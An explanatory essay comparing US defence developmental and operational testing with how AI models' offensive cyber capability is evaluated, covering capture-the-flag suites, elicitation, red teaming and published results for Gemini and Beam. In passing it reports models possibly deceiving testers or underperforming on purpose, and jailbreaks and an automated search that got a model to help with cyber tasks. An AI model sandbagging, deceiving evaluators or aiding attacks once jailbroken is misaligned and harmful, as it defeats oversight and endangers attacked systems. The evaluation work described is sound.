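# Developmental and operational testing as a model for evaluating AI cyberattack capability

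## Developmental testing, operational testing and AI cyber evaluation

The US Department of Defense tests new equipment in two ways. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building a system, and helps the builder or the paying customer find and fix faults and check that it meets technical requirements. Operational testing happens when the system is close to its final form. Testers who are independent of the builder have typical users operate it against realistic threats, and judge whether it works in its intended use. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee operational testing.

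A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, may be able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either alone or by helping a person. This ability is its offensive cyber capability. It is unsettled who should test for it, on which version of the model, and how closely the tests should match real conditions. The defence sector's split between developmental and operational testing offers one existing answer, and its value depends on the purpose of each kind of test.

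### Two kinds of defence test

Programme managers use developmental testing to reduce risk while a design can still change. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021), which reprints the department-wide rules with Air Force additions, the tests measure progress, identify problems, check compliance with the contract and prepare the system for operational testing. The work starts while officials are still writing the requirements, so that each requirement can be measured. Failures at this stage are useful because engineers can trace their causes and correct them more cheaply than they could later. Much of the testing is done without a complete system. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) lists component tests, modelling and simulation among the forms of developmental testing.

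The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability concerns whether people can keep the system working in the field, including its reliability, maintenance, training, logistics and safety.

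The same instruction requires the test article, the exact version of a system under test, to be production-representative in the initial operational test. This means it must be close enough to the fielded version for the results to carry over. Hardware must be made with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes planned for full production. Software must be tested with the hardware and software intended for deployment, along with the network operations and cyber defences that would surround them.

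| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and their causes; check contractual and technical requirements | Determine whether the system is effective and suitable in its intended use |
| Tester | The contractor and the government's developmental testers | An independent operational test agency |
| Test article | Components, models and prototypes, then near-final systems | A production-representative system |
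| Users | Mostly engineers and test staff, sometimes future operators | Trained operators typical of those who will use it |
| Threat | Whatever the technical question requires, including mock attacks late in development | The range of threats expected in service, based on current intelligence |
| Environment | Mostly controlled, with more mission conditions as the design matures | Realistic field conditions, with the other systems it depends on |
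| Decision informed | What to fix; whether to move to the next phase | Whether to begin full production or fielding |

Developmental and operational testing overlap in practice. Late developmental tests can stress a system in its mission environment, and those for business software use actual operators. Planners also use integrated testing, in which one event supplies data for both evaluations, as part of a wider effort to "shift left", or move tests and testers earlier in development. The Department of Defense still requires an initial operational test to cover any questions the integrated events left unanswered. After fielding, testers do follow-on operational testing when the system, its mission, its environment or the threat changes. The department expects this follow-on testing to be more dynamic for AI-enabled systems, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for testing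 the ones it acquires.

### Why the United States separated them

In developmental testing, a builder tests against a specification, which is only a forecast of what users will need. Suppose a contract calls for a radio that carries a voice over twenty kilometres, and the builder shows repeatedly that it does. A soldier may still be unable to work the controls in gloves, or may lose the signal as soon as an enemy jams it, because the contract did not cover gloves or jamming. More developmental testing would not reveal these problems if every test used the same contract to set its pass mark. Operational testing starts from the mission instead, and the National Research Council panel observed that it may be the only time before fielding that anyone examines the fully integrated system in realistic conditions.

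The panel's history puts more weight on incentives. Until the 1970s each military service ran its own operational tests, often through agencies that answered to the organisations developing the weapons, and test results seldom went straight to decision-makers. In 1971 Congress required the department to report operational test results to it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense then told the services to assign the tests to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. Programme staff still had a strong motive to keep unfavourable data from Congress, because programme managers won promotion by taking their programmes to the next milestone and tended to view deficiencies as things to repair later. The panel names this incentive as a primary reason for creating the post of Director in 1983.

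Two statutes now require this arrangement. Under 10 U.S.C. 139, the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may take no responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. Under 10 U.S.C. 4171, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first run, until testers have completed the initial operational test. The contractor's employees may not help to conduct that test, except in roles they would also fill when the system is deployed in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as an operational test.

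The Director's office was legally independent, but at first it relied heavily on the military services for its judgements. In 1987 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that many of the Director's reports repeated the services' own documents word for word. Officials accepted the finding and blamed a shortage of staff. By 1998 the National Research Council panel reported that the office relied less on the services' accounts. An outside tester in defence or AI may likewise only repeat what the builder told it if it has too few people to analyse the raw data.

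The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect in February 2026 under the department's new name, but the directives and instructions that authorize it carry the old one.

### How evaluators test a model's ability to attack

Defence cyber testers usually attack the system they are evaluating. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020), which divided the work into four developmental phases and two operational ones, is concerned with whether a system survives attack and keeps its mission going. AI evaluators reverse the roles: the model is the attacker, and the evaluators want to know how much damage it could do or help somebody to do. (The Department of War also tests offensive cyber tools of its own, under the same two headings.)

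*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), describes the main methods. The quickest is to ask the model about techniques, errors and next steps, and have a second language model grade the answers against a rubric written by specialists. AISI calibrates these automatic graders against human scores. Question sets cover many topics in a few days, but they do not resemble real use, and a model that describes an attack fluently may be unable to carry one out. AISI therefore advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

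Capture-the-flag challenges, which hackers also use for training and competition, require the solver to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run tools, read the results and recover from errors, and then leave it to work through the steps. Scoring is simple because the model either returns the right string or does not. The format overstates a model's ability in one respect, because the puzzles are designed to be solvable. It is also narrow. AISI has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area gives little reassurance about the others.

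A cyber range is a closed network that imitates real systems, so a model can attack it without harming anyone. A capture-the-flag challenge may involve one machine with one planted flaw, while on a range the model may have to break in, find passwords, move between machines and reach a particular target. Evaluators can also add defenders who try to stop it. A range exercise is therefore closer to an operational test, but someone has to build and maintain the network.

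Other methods use human participants. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, either by following the known steps of a crime or by starting from a broad goal and seeing how far the model gets. AISI values the depth of this work but notes that its teams usually try each scenario only once. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. If novices with the model complete tasks that novices without it cannot, the difference is the model's contribution. These studies come closest to the defence idea of a typical user, but they are slow, and the organisers must choose harmless tasks that still provide evidence about harm.

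AISI tests in tiers to limit the resources that evaluation takes. Automated tests come first and take days. A worrying or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of manual work, then to several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The scheme depends on the automated tests flagging the results that need further testing. AISI treats whether they do as an open question, since a false negative in the first tier could stop an evaluation that later tiers would have shown should continue.

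These results all depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. Evaluators may rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks or build it a better scaffold. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators failed to elicit it, and AISI says it is far from able to claim that it gets as much from a model as a determined attacker could. Evaluators who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Elicitation aims for a model's best performance, whereas defence operational testing measures how ordinary operators perform. AISI tries to match its elicitation to the threat under study, using prompts from real novices when the concern is an inexperienced criminal and specialised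 elicitation when it is a well-funded one.

Evaluators must also choose whether to leave the safeguards on. Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and access limits meant to stop misuse. Testing with safeguards on measures what a user of the released product could obtain. Testing with them off, or after testers have broken them, measures the underlying ability, which a criminal would gain by stealing the model or finding a way past its defences. The two results can differ widely for the same model, so a score means little unless the evaluator also reports the test article, which includes the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), its tools and the state of its safeguards.

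### Three points in a model's life

Evaluators can apply these methods at different times. The developer can begin internal tests during training and repeat them on each new checkpoint. These tests show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer decided in advance would trigger extra protections. They are also relevant to internal deployment, the company's own use of the model before its public release.

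In pre-deployment external testing, a body outside the developer tests a system before release. AISI does this testing with companies' cooperation and values it as a way to check their claims without a conflict of interest. The testing also gives developers feedback on attacks that their safeguards failed to stop. However, AISI considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

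In post-deployment monitoring, the developer watches for misuse or unexpected abilities as people use the model. Outside bodies can also rerun their tests on the released version. AISI would do so after a major update, after a tool such as web search is added, or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out abilities or defeat safeguards.

At first look, these three points match the defence division between developmental and operational testing. Internal tests correspond to developmental testing, since the builder runs them on a changing product and can act on the faults. External tests before release correspond to the initial operational test, since an independent body examines a nearly finished product. Monitoring corresponds closely to follow-on operational testing, since AISI's reasons for testing again, a changed system or a changed outside world, are nearly the same as the Department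 of Defense's.

The mapping is a hypothesis based mostly on when the testing happens and who does it, but operational testing requires more than that. An external team that tests a model on question sets with its safeguards off, then sends the developer a list of weaknesses, is independent, but its work has a developmental purpose. A developer that runs a finished model on a realistic range meets several conditions of operational testing but is not independent. Monitoring involves real users and real targets, but nobody designs the trial or sets a pass mark beforehand. For the mapping to hold, the external test would have to use the version that users will receive, with attackers and targets like those it will meet after release, and the result would have to count in the release decision.

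## What US defence guidance says about testing cyber security earlier

Since at least 2014, US defence officials have tried to get testers to carry out realistic attacks on the military's own systems earlier in development. In a memorandum, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2014) told programmes to involve operational testers early. The testers could then check that the security requirements were measurable, and learn why each requirement existed and where the system was meant to work. The memorandum kept operational cyber testing as a separate stage with two phases. Involving operational testers early creates a difficulty, because much of their value comes from judging a system they did not help build.

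The Pentagon first issued its *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* in July 2015, replaced it with version 2.0 in April 2018 and amended that version in February 2020. The guidebook applies to everything the department buys, from business software to weapons and industrial control systems, and is meant for programme managers and developmental and operational testers. A separate document, Instruction 3600.03, covers the department's own cyber weapons.

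### The six phases

In the 2020 text the Department of Defense divides the work as follows.

| Phase | Kind of work | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand cybersecurity requirements | Analysis | Check that the security requirements are complete and measurable, and plan the tests |
| 2. Characterize the attack surface | Analysis | Map the ways an attacker could get in and the harm that could follow |
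| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Developmental test | Search components, and later the whole system, for weaknesses alongside the engineers |
| 4. Adversarial cybersecurity developmental test | Developmental test | Imitate a real attacker while the system performs a simulated mission |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Operational test | Review earlier results and probe the system in an operational setting |
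| 6. Adversarial assessment | Operational test | Imitate a real attacker against a unit trained and equipped with the system |

The two analysis phases largely determine what the later tests can find. The Department of Defense warns that a contractor will build and test only to the written requirements, so testers read the design documents for security needs that the specification implies but does not state, early enough for officials to add them to the contract. They then map the attack surface, meaning every point at which an outsider could reach the system, including its network connections, suppliers and users. A programme often cannot repair every weakness before fielding, so testers also estimate which attacks would most damage the mission and use that ranking to decide how to use limited test time. One way to make the estimate is a tabletop exercise, in which testers, engineers and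 operators talk through an attack step by step.

During cooperative vulnerability identification, testers have whatever access to the system they need. The contractor starts with single components, well before a complete system exists, and the work moves on to larger assemblies as the design matures. Testers examine the software, look for badly configured network devices and check whether an attacker could exploit known flaws in commercial parts. Later they attempt penetration tests, combining several weaknesses to get further into the system than any one would allow. The department also recommends including the people who will defend the system. These defenders know about the attack, so they can adjust their sensors until they detect it. In a test without warning, they would first have to work out whether some odd behaviour was an attack, a maintenance fault or a harmless anomaly.

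The department calls each round of this work find-fix-verify. Testers report a weakness, the contractor repairs it, and the testers try again to confirm that the repair works. They repeat this until the team has dealt with every known exploitable weakness, if possible. Otherwise, the programme office records the remaining weaknesses and discloses them to the team that will run the adversarial test. Testers return to the analysis phases whenever the design or the threat changes significantly, because a new design may have a different attack surface. This process requires a contract that obliges the contractor to make repairs and a schedule that leaves time for retesting.

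An unnamed programme office describes one such loop in the guidebook. It had scheduled a comprehensive cooperative test a few months before its adversarial test, expecting to be ready to apply for its security approval. The cooperative test found vulnerabilities that earlier checks of the programme's security controls and configuration had missed. The manager judged these too risky to leave and postponed the adversarial test while the developers corrected the design. The delay cost money, but the developer estimated that the repairs would have cost significantly more after the initial operational test, when the system was going into the field. The case is weak evidence about cost, because the Department of Defense gives no sums and chose it for a guidebook that recommends early testing. It is better evidence that searching for weaknesses can find problems that checking security controls misses.

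In the adversarial developmental test, a team copies the methods of a likely attacker. It looks for undiscovered critical weaknesses and exploits every weakness fully to learn how much it could harm the mission. The team therefore needs a test environment where it can corrupt and then restore the system. In the guidebook's example, a system must have navigation data within 30 minutes of the start of a mission. Its navigation components must recover from an attack within the same 30 minutes, so the testers measure recovery time. The contractor should run these tests before delivering the system, with government testers taking part. The department also wants at least one before the production decision, with enough time afterwards for repairs.

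Operational testers then run a similar sequence of cooperative and adversarial assessments. The cooperative assessment draws on data from all earlier tests and provides reconnaissance for the final, adversarial one. In the adversarial assessment, testers measure how a realistic attack affects a military unit's mission and how well the defences hold up.

Both adversarial tests use realistic attack methods and can involve operators and defenders. The programme's chief developmental tester leads the first, while an operational test agency runs the second.

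### Moving the testers to the left

To "shift left", or test earlier, the Department of Defense asks programme managers to bring in contractor and government testers, including operational test agencies and red teams, shortly after a programme starts. This should happen before Milestone B, the decision that begins full-scale development. Managers are also asked to budget for these testers in the plan for buying the system.

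Testers who join this early have little to attack, and much of shifting left consists of influencing documents. Testers help to write measurable requirements and make sure that the contract requires the contractor to run certain tests and hand over the data. They also reserve laboratories and spare equipment that may take a long time to arrange, and recommend repairs to prototypes. The benefits of shifting left depend on the contract, because a tester who later finds a serious weakness has little power over a contractor who never agreed to fix it.

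The phrase is hard to date. In a briefing on 16 June 2021, *Cyber Testing* (Standard, 2021), Sarah Standard applied it to guidance that the Department of Defense had published in 2015, including the cybersecurity test guidebook. Standard was the technical director for cybersecurity and interoperability in the department's developmental testing office, so her use of the phrase is official, but it came six years after the guidance and does not show that officials were using it in 2015. The phrase also appears on the department's undated web page *T&E Guidebooks and Companion Guides*, in connection with DevSecOps, a way of working that combines software development, security and operations. DevSecOps programmes try to automate security checks throughout the life of the software.

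By then, Standard's office had started an initiative called Shift Left in Cyber, which went further than asking testers to attend meetings earlier. It aimed to hold several developmental tests during a programme instead of one after the system was complete, and to make those tests more than scans and checks of security controls. It also focused on testing by the contractor, including tests of the contractor's own development environment and tools, which an attacker could use to tamper with a system before delivery.

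### Sharing tests without merging them

Early involvement also lets operational testers help plan integrated tests. Developmental testers, operational testers and security-approval staff agree on common objectives and decide in advance what data each group needs. They can reuse results from contractor laboratories and security inspections. The Department of Defense sees a further advantage in holding shared events on an emulated network, where testers can try destructive attacks that the rules of a live network may prohibit.

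Integrated events do not remove the need for a dedicated initial operational test. Before using data from a shared event, operational testers must consider whether the system was production-representative and the conditions were operationally realistic. Their judgement depends on the question the test is trying to answer, so the same event may be good evidence for one purpose and poor evidence for another. For example, a laboratory test can show that a login component has a flaw, which will also be present in the field if the fielded system uses the same component, but it cannot show whether a busy crew would notice an intruder. Results from an unfinished system, like scores from an early model checkpoint, may also stop being accurate as the product changes.

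Integrated testing therefore saves effort mostly on technical questions. Operational testers can learn early where the weak points are and avoid repeating work, but they still have to test how people use the finished system under attack.

### What programmes did with the guidance

In practice, many programmes concentrated on getting an authorization to operate, the approval an official must grant before a defence system can run on the department's networks. Programmes earn it through the Risk Management Framework, a process for choosing, implementing and checking security controls. Standard told her 2021 audience that contracts for developmental cyber testing had come to focus on this approval and still did. The contracts called for scans for known vulnerabilities and the use of standard secure settings.

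The approval process examines whether each planned control is in place and meets the standard. According to the Department of Defense, it does not test how well the controls work together when someone attacks the system during a mission, or whether connections with other systems create new risks. The guidebook's example is an intrusion detection system, which is useless if it does not log break-in attempts or if the operators fail to recognise them. A programme can therefore meet every requirement for approval and still be easy to attack.

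Standard reported that operational testers' red teams showed that systems with an authorization to operate were vulnerable, typically using only low-level attack methods. She added that operational testing routinely found defence systems to be "usually not very secure or very enduring". She said the 2015 guidance was well intended, but its execution and resources were poor or came too late, and staff training dealt mainly with the approval process. Many people treated cyber security as a separate, parallel job belonging to one person on the programme.

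The briefing also listed excuses that operational test agencies had collected from programmes in about 2017 and 2018. Some programmes argued that their existing authorization to operate covered the developmental tests. Others pointed out that developmental cyber testing had no real authority behind it because "It's only a guidebook". Programmes outside the Director's direct oversight said that the Director's memorandum was only a recommendation for them. Others said that the contract or the test plan did not mention the testing, or that arranging it would take too long when the system had to be fielded. Several of these excuses accurately described a programme's paperwork. If nobody had written cyber testing into the contract at the start, the contractor had no duty to do it. The guidebook recommended involving test organisations early to prevent this, and Standard listed the failure to do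 so among the problems that persisted in 2021.

Standard's briefing contains no figures for how many systems failed, how serious the faults were or how much they cost to repair. She worked for the office that promotes developmental testing, so she had a reason to stress how little of it programmes were doing well. The red teams' results show that security approval was a poor substitute for testing a system by attacking it. They do not show whether early adversarial testing would have prevented the late failures, because that would require comparing programmes that did it with similar ones that did not. The Shift Left in Cyber initiative planned to measure the impact of involving testers early, which suggests that the office did not yet have a good measure of it.

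Many programmes most likely never really tried what the guidance asked for. Officials made an early check a condition of approval and paid contractors to pass it. Independent operational tests then showed that passing the check meant little. If the department had dropped those tests because programmes were already testing early, it might not have discovered the problem before an adversary did.

### The 2025 and 2026 rules

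The department spent several years preparing to replace the six phases. A slide in a June 2023 webinar from CSIAC (2023), a defence information centre for cyber security, compared the existing phases with planned future testing. Under the plan, contractor, developmental, operational and live-fire testing would be parts of one continuing effort that included automated tests. The scope of testing would grow as the system matured, and programmes would add dedicated tests as needed to collect data. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) later announced that a revised manual would retire the phases, along with terms such as "cooperative vulnerability identification", and said it expected the new material in spring 2024.

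The Department of War approved its manual on developmental cyber testing, Manual 5000.103, on 19 February 2026, and it took effect six days later. It replaces the six phases with a cycle in which testers plan, prepare, execute, evaluate and report. They repeat the cycle as often as the programme needs, using what they learned in one round to plan the next. The old analysis phases are now part of planning, where a working group still examines the requirements, maps the attack surface and ranks the risks to the mission. Testers may combine cooperative and adversarial methods in a single event, often called purple team testing, provided that they keep the two from interfering with each other.

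Several of the rules address complaints that Standard made in 2021. The manual's procedures are binding, and for some of the most closely watched programmes only an Under Secretary can approve an exception. Programme managers must put developmental cyber testing into their contracts, and the government must observe all of the contractor's cyber tests. The Department of War now requires developmental cyber testing before every authorization decision in a system's life, and states that the approval process cannot replace the tests. Managers must give the authorizing official all their current test results. When the contractor delivers a version of the system, the government's test team recommends whether to accept it or send it back for repair.

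The manual also makes early testing easier by letting testers use a closed cyber range without a security authorization or a certified red team. It requires programmes to budget for test articles that they can destroy or restore, so that testers have enough equipment to try damaging attacks.

It is too soon to know whether these changes work. The manual has been in force for less than eight months, and programmes that signed contracts before then may still include little cyber testing. Programmes could also come to treat the required test before each authorization as just another item to complete for approval. The manual reduces this risk somewhat by requiring testers from outside the development team, but it cannot guarantee that programmes will pay for enough of them.

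### Testing again after fielding

Developmental cyber testing does not end when a system enters service. The Department of War expects testers to assess the risks again after any of these changes:

- new software releases, upgrades and other changes to the system or its architecture
- new or altered components and technology, including replacements for hardware that is no longer approved
- new attacker abilities, methods or routes of attack, and newly identified vulnerabilities
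- changes in connected systems, suppliers, development environments or the channels that distribute software
- changes in the mission or in how the military intends to use the system.

Some of these changes happen without the programme doing anything. The Department of Defense's guidebook gave the example of a modified mission planning system, which can affect every other system that uses its plans. A weakness that testers rated as low risk and left alone may also become serious over time. For similar reasons, the department recommended returning to formal testing, including follow-on operational testing, and asked programmes to at least update their assessment of mission risk after any significant change. According to Standard, however, programmes in 2021 had no cyber testing planned for systems in service and were not required to plan any.

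The manual's list applies to developmental testing, which weakens the idea that developmental tests come before fielding and operational tests after it. A large software update to a fielded system brings new faults, which somebody has to find and fix before anyone can say whether the updated system works in the field. For software that changes often, both kinds of testing continue for as long as the system is in use.

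### What still separates the two kinds of test

Developmental cyber tests now look much like operational ones. The Department of War wants developmental testers to use the methods of real attackers, in contested conditions that include broken and intermittent communications. They should involve representative operators, maintainers and defenders when practicable and, where they can, work directly on vehicles and aircraft configured as realistically as possible. They must also be independent of the team that develops the system.

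The department still keeps developmental and operational cyber testing separate. Developmental testing does not replace the operational test, and programmes must finish verifying their repairs before the final review of whether the system is ready for operational testing. The *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, published in February 2025, covers operational cyber testing and builds on the department's 2024 instruction on operational testing. For programmes on the Director's oversight list, following this guidebook is a key factor in whether the Director's office considers a test plan adequate.

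Developmental testers still report to those who can repair the system, while operational testers report to officials who can refuse to field it. When one government test event supplies data for both kinds of testing, the organisations responsible for each must evaluate the data independently. The test teams must also write separate objectives for each and have the appropriate authorities approve them.

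## The case for testing early, inside the developer

The people who run an early test can usually act on the result. Engineers who learn midway through training that a model has become good at breaking into computers can tighten the security around it, change the training data, limit which employees may use it and start building safeguards. Outside testers who learn this a week before launch have far fewer options. The developer also has every checkpoint, knows how it trained the model and can switch off the model's refusals. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the process as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides on a release, which is close to the find-fix-verify loop that defence testers use.

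A model that can attack computers may also do harm before it is released, because somebody may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act in ways nobody intended. If that risk is serious, the developer is best placed to test the model in time.

### How a developer runs a cyber evaluation

Several leading AI developers publish their capability thresholds in safety frameworks. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of such developers, describes how they check a model against those thresholds.

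The team and outside specialists start by writing a threat model, which describes how a serious attack might unfold, who would carry it out and which stages are hard for that person today. For example, a criminal who can write a convincing phishing email but cannot find a new software flaw would gain most from a model that finds flaws, so the team would test for that.

The team then chooses what to test. Some developers skip the full assessment for models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the model has specialised abilities. For a full assessment, the best version to test is the one the company will release, or one very like it. That version exists only at the end of development, so some developers test a checkpoint close to it and use automated measurements to confirm that later training has not changed the model too much. The Forum warns that these techniques are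 not yet reliable, and says developers make cautious assumptions about how much more capable a later version might be.

Refusals can hide a model's underlying ability, so developers keep a "low-refusal" version for assessment only, and may train it further on the skills that worry them. The Forum's reason is that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or basic extra training.

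Like AISI, developers try to match their elicitation to the attacker they have in mind. They try to separate problems that an attacker would quickly fix, such as a bad prompt or a broken tool, from limits that would stop the attacker too. They may also leave a margin for improvement, because people outside the company keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and an ability that nobody could draw out at launch may be available months later.

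The Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which grow more realistic and more expensive:

- In a relative capability assessment, the team compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the company has already judged safe enough. The tests are mostly automatic and take days.
- In a bottleneck assessment, the team tests for the particular skills whose absence holds attackers back. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.
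- In a threat simulation, the team reproduces a long stretch of an attack. For example, the model may have to find and exploit unknown flaws in test software without human guidance. These simulations are so costly that companies may not run one for every model.

Finally, the team compares the results with the threshold. Developers write thresholds in words, such as an ability to give decisive help with an attack on critical infrastructure, but the tests produce scores. If a model solves two-thirds of the single-machine challenges and none of the network exercises, someone still has to judge whether it is above or below the threshold. The Forum calls translating scores into that judgment one of the most challenging parts of a bottleneck assessment. In biology, some developers compare novices using the model with human experts, and rule out serious risk as long as the novices perform well below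 the experts.

A company that earns money from releasing models writes the threshold, picks the tasks, decides when elicitation has gone far enough and interprets the score. The Forum reports that most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. Some add internal reviewers, write down their methods before testing, or give the final decision to people who did not run the tests. These arrangements protect against honest mistakes and pressure from a single project, but much less against pressure from the company's leaders, to whom both teams answer. The American military services had the same weakness when they ran their own operational tests before the 1970s. The Forum's description comes from the industry, so it is better evidence of what developers say they do than of how consistently they do it.

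### Early warnings, and what an unfinished model hides

The Forum accepts that developers can test close to launch for misuse by people with few resources, since this usually becomes serious only after a wide release. It wants earlier attention to abilities that could cause harm without any release. These include acting autonomously, deceiving testers, and skills that would be especially dangerous if a capable adversary stole the model. Offensive cyber capability belongs in both groups, because a beginner could ask a public chatbot for help with malware after release, and a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) before then.

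Running a full evaluation on every checkpoint would take too long, so developers watch for leading indicators, which are quick measurements that may signal a jump in ability. One is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Low perplexity on technical material suggests that the model has learned a good deal about the subject, and engineers can measure it before the model can answer questions properly. Other indicators are scores on standard benchmarks and partial credit on hard tasks, which can show progress before the model completes any of them. Some developers have started to build dashboards that track these figures during training.

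An unusual departure from the pattern of earlier models calls for closer testing. If that testing confirms the worry, the company can strengthen security for the rest of the training run and add controls before its own staff use the model. The Forum says an unexpectedly low score may also be a reason to investigate, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Early tests can understate what the finished model will be able to do. An unfinished model may fail a challenge because it cannot yet follow instructions or use tools, even though it has most of the necessary knowledge. Later training can also add a great deal of capability. Reflection, an American company, trained its Beam model by reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with automatic rewards) for four weeks. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that capabilities kept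 improving with more of this training, with no sign of a plateau. A cyber test at the start of those four weeks could have badly understated the finished model's abilities.

Safeguards also change between checkpoints. Reflection trained a separate version of Beam for safety. Its refusals of harmful requests rose by about 8% in relative terms during reinforcement learning, then fell by about 4% when Reflection merged its specialised models into one. A safeguard test between those two stages would have slightly overstated the merged model's refusal rate.

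A high score on an unfinished model is a strong reason to act, because further training will probably not remove the skill, but a low score justifies little more than continuing development and testing again. As in defence, the finished system still needs its own test, and early testing is useful in practice because it helps developers decide how much time to reserve for that final test.

### Two suites of fifty challenges

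*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built a suite of tests around real attacks. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had collected from over 20 countries. From this and other incident data they chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws. They used records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to work out which stages are most expensive for attackers. They reasoned that AI would do the most damage by making those stages cheap.

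The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a Google model of the time, on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a contractor that later renamed itself Irregular. They allowed the model 30 shell commands per challenge, and it solved 11 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% at malware development, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often got a command slightly wrong, which ruined long sequences of steps, and it tended to repeat small variations of a failing plan. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

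The result is now of historical interest because models have improved greatly, but its limits still matter for later tests. Thirty commands is few for a difficult break-in, and some of the percentages probably rest on very few successes. The lowest could come from one success in sixteen attempts. The breakdown by skill was more useful than the total because it gave defenders a reason to look at evasion, which the researchers thought other evaluations had neglected.

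Reflection published its test results for Beam in November 2026, along with the model's weights. The company had run 50 challenges from Irregular on its own computers. Forty tested single skills, and ten came from CyScenarioBench, a set of longer exercises in which the model has to explore a target, find a flaw, write the attack and continue after breaking in.

| | Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Reflection, November 2026 |
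|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | Beam |
| Commands allowed per challenge | 30 | 1,000 |
| Difficulty of the 50 challenges | 2 trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium, 12 hard | 14 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard, 1 expert |
| Challenges solved | 2 trivial, 4 easy, 4 medium, 1 hard | 9 easy, about half of the medium, some of the hard, not the expert one |
| Developer's conclusion | No breakthrough abilities for attackers | "Limited" cyber risk |

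The two columns do not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the challenges, the difficulty labels and the number of commands all differ.

Reflection also ran the challenges on other models with published weights. The best two solved 31 of the 50, and the weakest solved 6. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one solved the expert challenge. Beam did better than the other Western models in the comparison and worse than the leaders. Reflection concluded that Beam is a capable assistant for standard break-ins but cannot carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish.

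Reflection names two limits. The score depends partly on the harness, or scaffold, and Reflection used its general-purpose harness without adapting it to cyber work. The challenges are also a simplified substitute for real attacks, because they run in isolated sandboxes and do not test whether a model can maintain access or defeat a hardened target. Reflection thinks neither limit changes its overall conclusion.

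Some odd results weaken that confidence. Most of the models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges, but Beam missed five, even though it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. The Frontier Model Forum treats very uneven performance on similar tasks as a possible sign of a fault in the test. The harness may have failed on some easy challenges, or Beam may have refused them, since Reflection had given it cyber-specific refusal training. Reflection reports refusal rates for several of its biology tests but none for this suite.

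Refusals matter more than usual for Beam because anyone can download and retrain it. Gray Swan, a security company that Reflection hired, also tested whether pressure could make Beam help with harmful tasks. Individual attempts to get help with cyber requests rarely worked, but a persistent automated search succeeded in most scenarios.

Reflection's threshold is also relative. Reflection rates a model "Limited" if it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar models whose weights are already public, and it also weighed the benefit of open release to defenders. This is a reasonable way to judge the effect of one release, but successive models, each slightly better than the last, could all be rated "Limited" while the capability available to attackers rose a great deal.

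### What a hired contractor contributes

Irregular supplied the 50 challenges, which Reflection ran and scored itself. Irregular also ran a separate evaluation with its own private challenges, in which Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, and completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. Irregular judged that the model could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but, "in its tested form", did not materially change the threat.

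Both jobs are developmental testing. The first resembles a manufacturer buying test equipment. The second is more independent because outside specialists chose the tasks and interpreted the results. The challenges were also unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. The second job is still not an operational test, because the developer hired Irregular, supplied the model and published the findings in its own report, and Irregular could not delay the release.

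The agreement between the two evaluations is mildly reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if their challenges had come from unrelated sources. Both used Irregular's challenges, so any kind of attack that Irregular overlooked would be missing from each. A developer that wants to find its blind spots would do better to hire a second contractor than to ask the first one to test again.

Developers also often control what contractors may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports a contract that barred an evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Such terms do little harm to developmental testing, because the developer can still learn about faults and fix them, but they matter much more if the public is supposed to rely on the result.

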